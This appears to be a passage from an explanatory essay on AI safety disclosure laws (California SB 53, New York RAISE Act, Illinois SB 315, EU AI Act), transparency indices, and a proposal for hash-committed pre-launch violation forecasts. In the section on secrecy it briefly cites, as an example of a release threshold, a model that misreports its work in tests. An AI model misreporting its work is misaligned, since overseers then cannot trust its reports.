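A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the government may learn about a dangerous unreleased model without the public knowing.

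New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires nearly the same reports as California's law, but the framework must describe the company's approach "in detail". Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. These sums are small for such companies, though a public lawsuit might do more damage by hurting their reputations.

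Under the RAISE Act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement works as a registration and doesn't involve state approval of any model. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

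Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the Illinois law has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test its framework required, which is hard to learn from a system card. But a company with a weak framework could easily pass such an audit.

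The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable allows the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and reduce serious risks. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They also agree not to release a model if they conclude that its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The reports should therefore contain the reasoning that system cards often lack, but the code requires companies to publish summaries only where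 these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Report | Test | Refusal to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Public, at or before release | Whatever the company's framework promises | Only if the framework promises it |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | Public, at or before release | Whatever the company's framework promises | Only if the framework promises it |
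| Illinois SB 315 | Begins at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent audit of compliance | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act and code | In force, with enforcement powers | Mainly to the AI Office | Required for the most powerful models | Under the code, if the company finds the risks unacceptable |

Even in Europe, the company makes the first judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. The American laws mostly require companies to disclose how they test their systems and make decisions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also defend California's approach, but they stress that the state must be able to check what companies report, which will require a stronger system of independent evaluation. California may soon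 go further. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for new laws, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Measuring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions cover training data, computing power, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. In December 2025 the average for 13 companies was 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14.

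The fall in the average exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers made the questions harder and assessed a somewhat different group of companies. The gaps between companies in the same year are better evidence. But many questions are about topics such as the sources of training data, which have little to do with whether a model was ready for release, so IBM's high score doesn't mean it explains its release decisions twice as well as Anthropic does.

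The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The panel considers both what companies do and what they disclose, so a company could get a poor grade for bad practices it has described openly.

Neither index directly measures how well a company explains a particular release. A more useful index would score each card on whether it gives a pass mark for each evaluation that could block release, names the people who made the decision, and records any objections.

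### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. A full list of the questions in a weapons test could help an attacker, and published questions might end up in the next model's training data. Real conversations contain people's medical and family problems. Details of training methods would help competitors and possibly speed up a race the company says it wants to slow.

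SB 53 and the RAISE Act both allow a developer to remove information from what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the complete version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, because an investigator can later check whether the removed information was really secret or only embarrassing to the company.

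Companies withhold much more than these reasons justify. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing that a model fails if it misreports its work in more than 10% of tests, or that two of seven reviewers wanted more time. Competitors might learn something about the company's standards, but not how to build a better model. Neither fact would reveal anything about a user.

Staff may write less frankly if they expect the public to read their objections, and colleagues may put pressure on a reviewer who is easy to identify. Companies could mostly avoid these problems by publishing a short anonymous summary of each serious objection, along with their response. If the team is very small, even a summary might reveal who objected, so it would be better to give the objection only to the board or an auditor.

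### Publishing forecasts before launch

OpenAI's deployment simulation gives developers another way to disclose useful information without revealing much. OpenAI has already tried this on a small scale. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs before accounting for the safeguards around the model.

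The usual reasons for secrecy mostly don't apply to such a forecast. It combines so many conversations that it doesn't expose anyone's private life, and it doesn't show an attacker how to produce a violation. Competitors would learn little about how the company trained the model. They would learn that a launch was near, but the company could prevent that by publishing all its forecasts on a fixed schedule.

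Alternatively, the company could first publish only a hash, a short code computed from the text of the forecast. Changing even one digit of the forecast would change the code, so the company couldn't alter its prediction later without anyone noticing. Before computing the hash, it would add random characters to the text so that outsiders couldn't work out the numbers by trial and error. After the launch, it would publish the forecast and the random characters, and anyone could check that they matched the code. If the company cancelled the model, the public would at least know that an unpublished forecast existed.

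A forecast is useful to outsiders only if the company also publishes the actual rate of violations. It would have to measure that rate without the outer safeguards, since a good filter could otherwise make a forecast that was too low look cautious. The company could also protect itself by predicting far too many violations, so overestimates should count as errors too.

Only the company has the conversations, so an outside auditor would have to confirm the real rate. The auditor would also need to check the grader, because comparing the two rates doesn't reveal violations that the grader always misses. This would be manageable, and much narrower than judging whether the whole model is safe.

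Forecasts can't replace the rest of a system card. They miss very rare failures, and a correct forecast of 47 violations doesn't show that 47 is acceptable. A company could explain part of its judgment about what is acceptable by publishing a limit with the forecast, such as a commitment not to release the model if it expects more than 60 violations. Readers could then check before the launch whether the company was following its own rule, and debate whether 60 was the right limit.
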